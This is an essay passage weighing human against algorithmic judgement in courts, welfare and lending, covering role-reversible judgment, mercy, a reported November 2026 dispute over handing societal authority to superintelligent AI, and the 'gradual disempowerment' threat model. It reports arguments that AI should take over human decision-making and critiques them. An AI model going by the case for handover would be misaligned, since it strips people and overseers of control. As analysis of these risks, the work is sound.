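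Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers who take a certain detour are inflating the fare, and a company dismisses everyone who takes it. An honest driver who took the detour to avoid a closed road loses his job for what other drivers did. His honesty could not have changed the outcome, so the rule also gives drivers on that route little reason to be honest.

Huq treats this mainly as a loss of deterrence, which he says is the state's concern and not the individual's. He seems to overlook the driver's own interest in a rule that he can satisfy by behaving well. Huq is right that most of the government systems he discusses make predictions, but Robodebt and Uber's fraud checks made findings about the past. Such cases require evidence about the person, but software can check a road closure as easily as an official can. Institutions can use this argument to decide what evidence to look for, but not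 whether a person or software should weigh it.

### A judge who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that software should not replace human jurors, however good its verdicts become, until the legal system also has robot defendants. In a democracy people govern themselves, so those who judge should be open to judgement in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day face the same charge under the same law, whereas software could not.

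They mean this as a reason of principle that would still hold if machines became better in every practical way. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For instance, people who are exempt from a rule may apply it carelessly or for their own benefit, which is one reason to want judges who live under their own rulings. A machine that gains nothing from a harsh ruling might not need that safeguard.

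The argument also fits jurors better than it fits most people who now make decisions. An American judge could in theory be a defendant, but a judge on a good salary is very unlikely to be jailed for lack of $300. Few of the officials who designed Robodebt were likely to need the benefit. If role reversal matters as much as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think, that is a reason to object to many human decision-makers too, and to put former claimants on welfare tribunals.

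Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connect the idea to mercy, which brings the argument back to the encyclical. They hold that judges show mercy more readily when they can imagine themselves in the defendant's place, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. A court could, for example, program its software to reduce the sentence of anyone who cares for a sick child. But that would be another rule, and a defendant who met its conditions would be entitled to the shorter sentence rather than shown mercy.

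A language model needn't work from a fixed list, though. It could read the roofer's whole story and recommend leniency for reasons nobody had written down beforehand. It might then do everything a merciful judge does except understand, from its own case, what it would be like to go to jail. That difference will matter to someone who values mercy for what it shows about a community, but it may not matter to the roofer, who wants to get home to his daughter.

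A formula can also make some allowance for the hope that people change. The Public Safety Assessment, used in bail decisions, gives fewer points for a missed hearing after two years, but it still counts a conviction, however old. Its designers could have made convictions count for less over time too, and a legislature could require them to. That would mean forgiving people on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had changed.

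Huq argues that the demand for mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. This is correct, but removing the possibility of mercy could still be a loss. Prisoners, for example, would lose something if their country abolished pardons, even though nobody has a right to one.

Letting human judges show mercy also means that defendants can get different sentences for the same crime depending on which judge they draw, a problem that defenders of mercy tend to overlook. American federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court let judges depart from them. The differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places according to the studies Huq cites, and some studies found that the gap between races grew as well. Huq doubts that judges were fitting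 sentences more closely to offenders, though it is possible.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against moving straight from facts like these to automation. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so showing that human judges are flawed doesn't show that machines would improve on them. This is a fair warning about any particular machine, but it doesn't cover the harder case where someone has compared the two and the machine has done better by every standard that people can agree to measure.

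### Which humans are at the centre

The humans in "keep humans at the centre" are usually the officials, although the phrase sounds as though it includes everybody. A bank can keep its loan officer at the centre of a decision while the electrician applying for the loan has no part in it. She may benefit if the officer listens to her, but protecting the officer's authority for its own sake does nothing for her.

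Some critics object to the word "human" itself. The Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter argued in a 2003 essay that European thinkers had presented one kind of person, whom she called "Man", as the whole of humanity, so that colonised and enslaved people counted as lesser versions. Her argument also bears on hearings, because a process that relies on talking to an official favours applicants who speak the official's language and know which facts will be persuasive. A claimant with a stammer or a foreign accent might do better filling in a form.

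Huq suggests that dignity may sometimes favour the machine for a similar reason. It can be humiliating to appear before an official who looks over your failings and quickly ranks you, and who may dislike you. People confide in the therapy chatbot Woebot because they don't feel judged. The Dutch parents whom officials called an "Antillean nest" had good reason to want less human attention, although the software also scored non-citizens higher.

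Leo XIV criticises the posthumanist movement, which questions whether humans deserve their special place, because he thinks that anyone who wants to surpass the human being will find it easier to treat some lives as less worthy. His own account doesn't make dignity depend on what people can do, so it protects those who can't speak for themselves. A secular defender of human judgement needs an equally broad account, because if people matter for how well they reason, those with severe dementia matter less, and a machine that reasons better might matter more.

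### The dispute of November 2026

The same questions now arise about whole societies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) cites people familiar with internal discussions who say some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). As Mills summarises the reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars take over once they are safer than human drivers.

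Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety depend on the decision. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

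Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that the expectation of a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that some, but not all, of them welcome it.

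Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stands by its story.

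Amodei defended one of his earlier remarks, about autonomous weapons, but said nothing about the February interview, so The Straits Times was only partly right that he did not address his earlier remarks. Instead of discussing the interview, he drew a general distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said his views on automating tasks were mixed.

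The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit most of the decisions people now complain about. Deciding on a van loan is a task for the bank, but it is also an exercise of power over the electrician. Sentencing an offender is both a task for a judge and part of governing. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency in government, it should also matter to some extent in these decisions.

The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar gap. Everyone agrees on what a crash is, and the passenger has already chosen where to go, but people disagree about how much punishment a robbery deserves, so it isn't clear what a "more accurate" sentence would be. In 2020 Huq also thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, but mainly because he expected them to be incapable of such decisions for the foreseeable future. That reason is weaker now that software can draft legal rulings.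 People would still disagree about values however capable the software became, and someone would have to choose whose values it applied. Leo XIV makes this point about attempts to build ethical AI when he says that a more moral machine isn't enough "if that morality is determined by a few".

Amodei's autocracy argument doesn't rule out all delegation, either. An elected parliament can authorise software to assess taxes, just as it authorises officials. This is delegation rather than a handover as long as voters can later reverse the decision.

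### When each step makes sense

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose that ability without ever deciding to give it up. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to pay attention to what people want. This could happen without any machine rebelling, since each replacement may be sensible by itself, and a company or country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. The losses also reinforce one another, since people who earn less can usually do less to influence politics.

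Robodebt did this on a small scale when it removed the limit that officers' time had set on debt collection. Huq acknowledges that relying only on machines makes it cheaper for a state to use its power. Officials can also refuse an order or warn a journalist, which gives everyone else some protection from the state.

The case for deferring to the machine rests on comparing mistakes one decision at a time, and by that measure the bank should replace its officers. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens after thousands of institutions have made the same sensible choice. Their argument is a forecast, and nobody has measured how much influence people lose with each step. It may be too gloomy, since most children and pensioners do no paid work and governments still look after them. But those protections developed in states that needed most of their other citizens, and it is unclear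 how well they would last in a state that didn't.

AI companies already face the problem in their own work. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he didn't say where the line should be. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep a formal right to overrule the machines without knowing when to use it.

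They would also no longer be able to tell whether the machine was still more accurate. The imagined bank found that its software misjudged 100 applicants in 1,000 and its officers 200. Once it has dismissed the officers, it has nobody to compare the software with. It can't learn much from its refusals either, because it never sees whether the people it turned away would have repaid. To keep checking, it would have to lend to a few of them at random and keep some experienced officers working on real cases. A parliament that hands a class of decisions to software could require the same checks, and let the authority lapse after a few years unless the agency proves again that the software does better.
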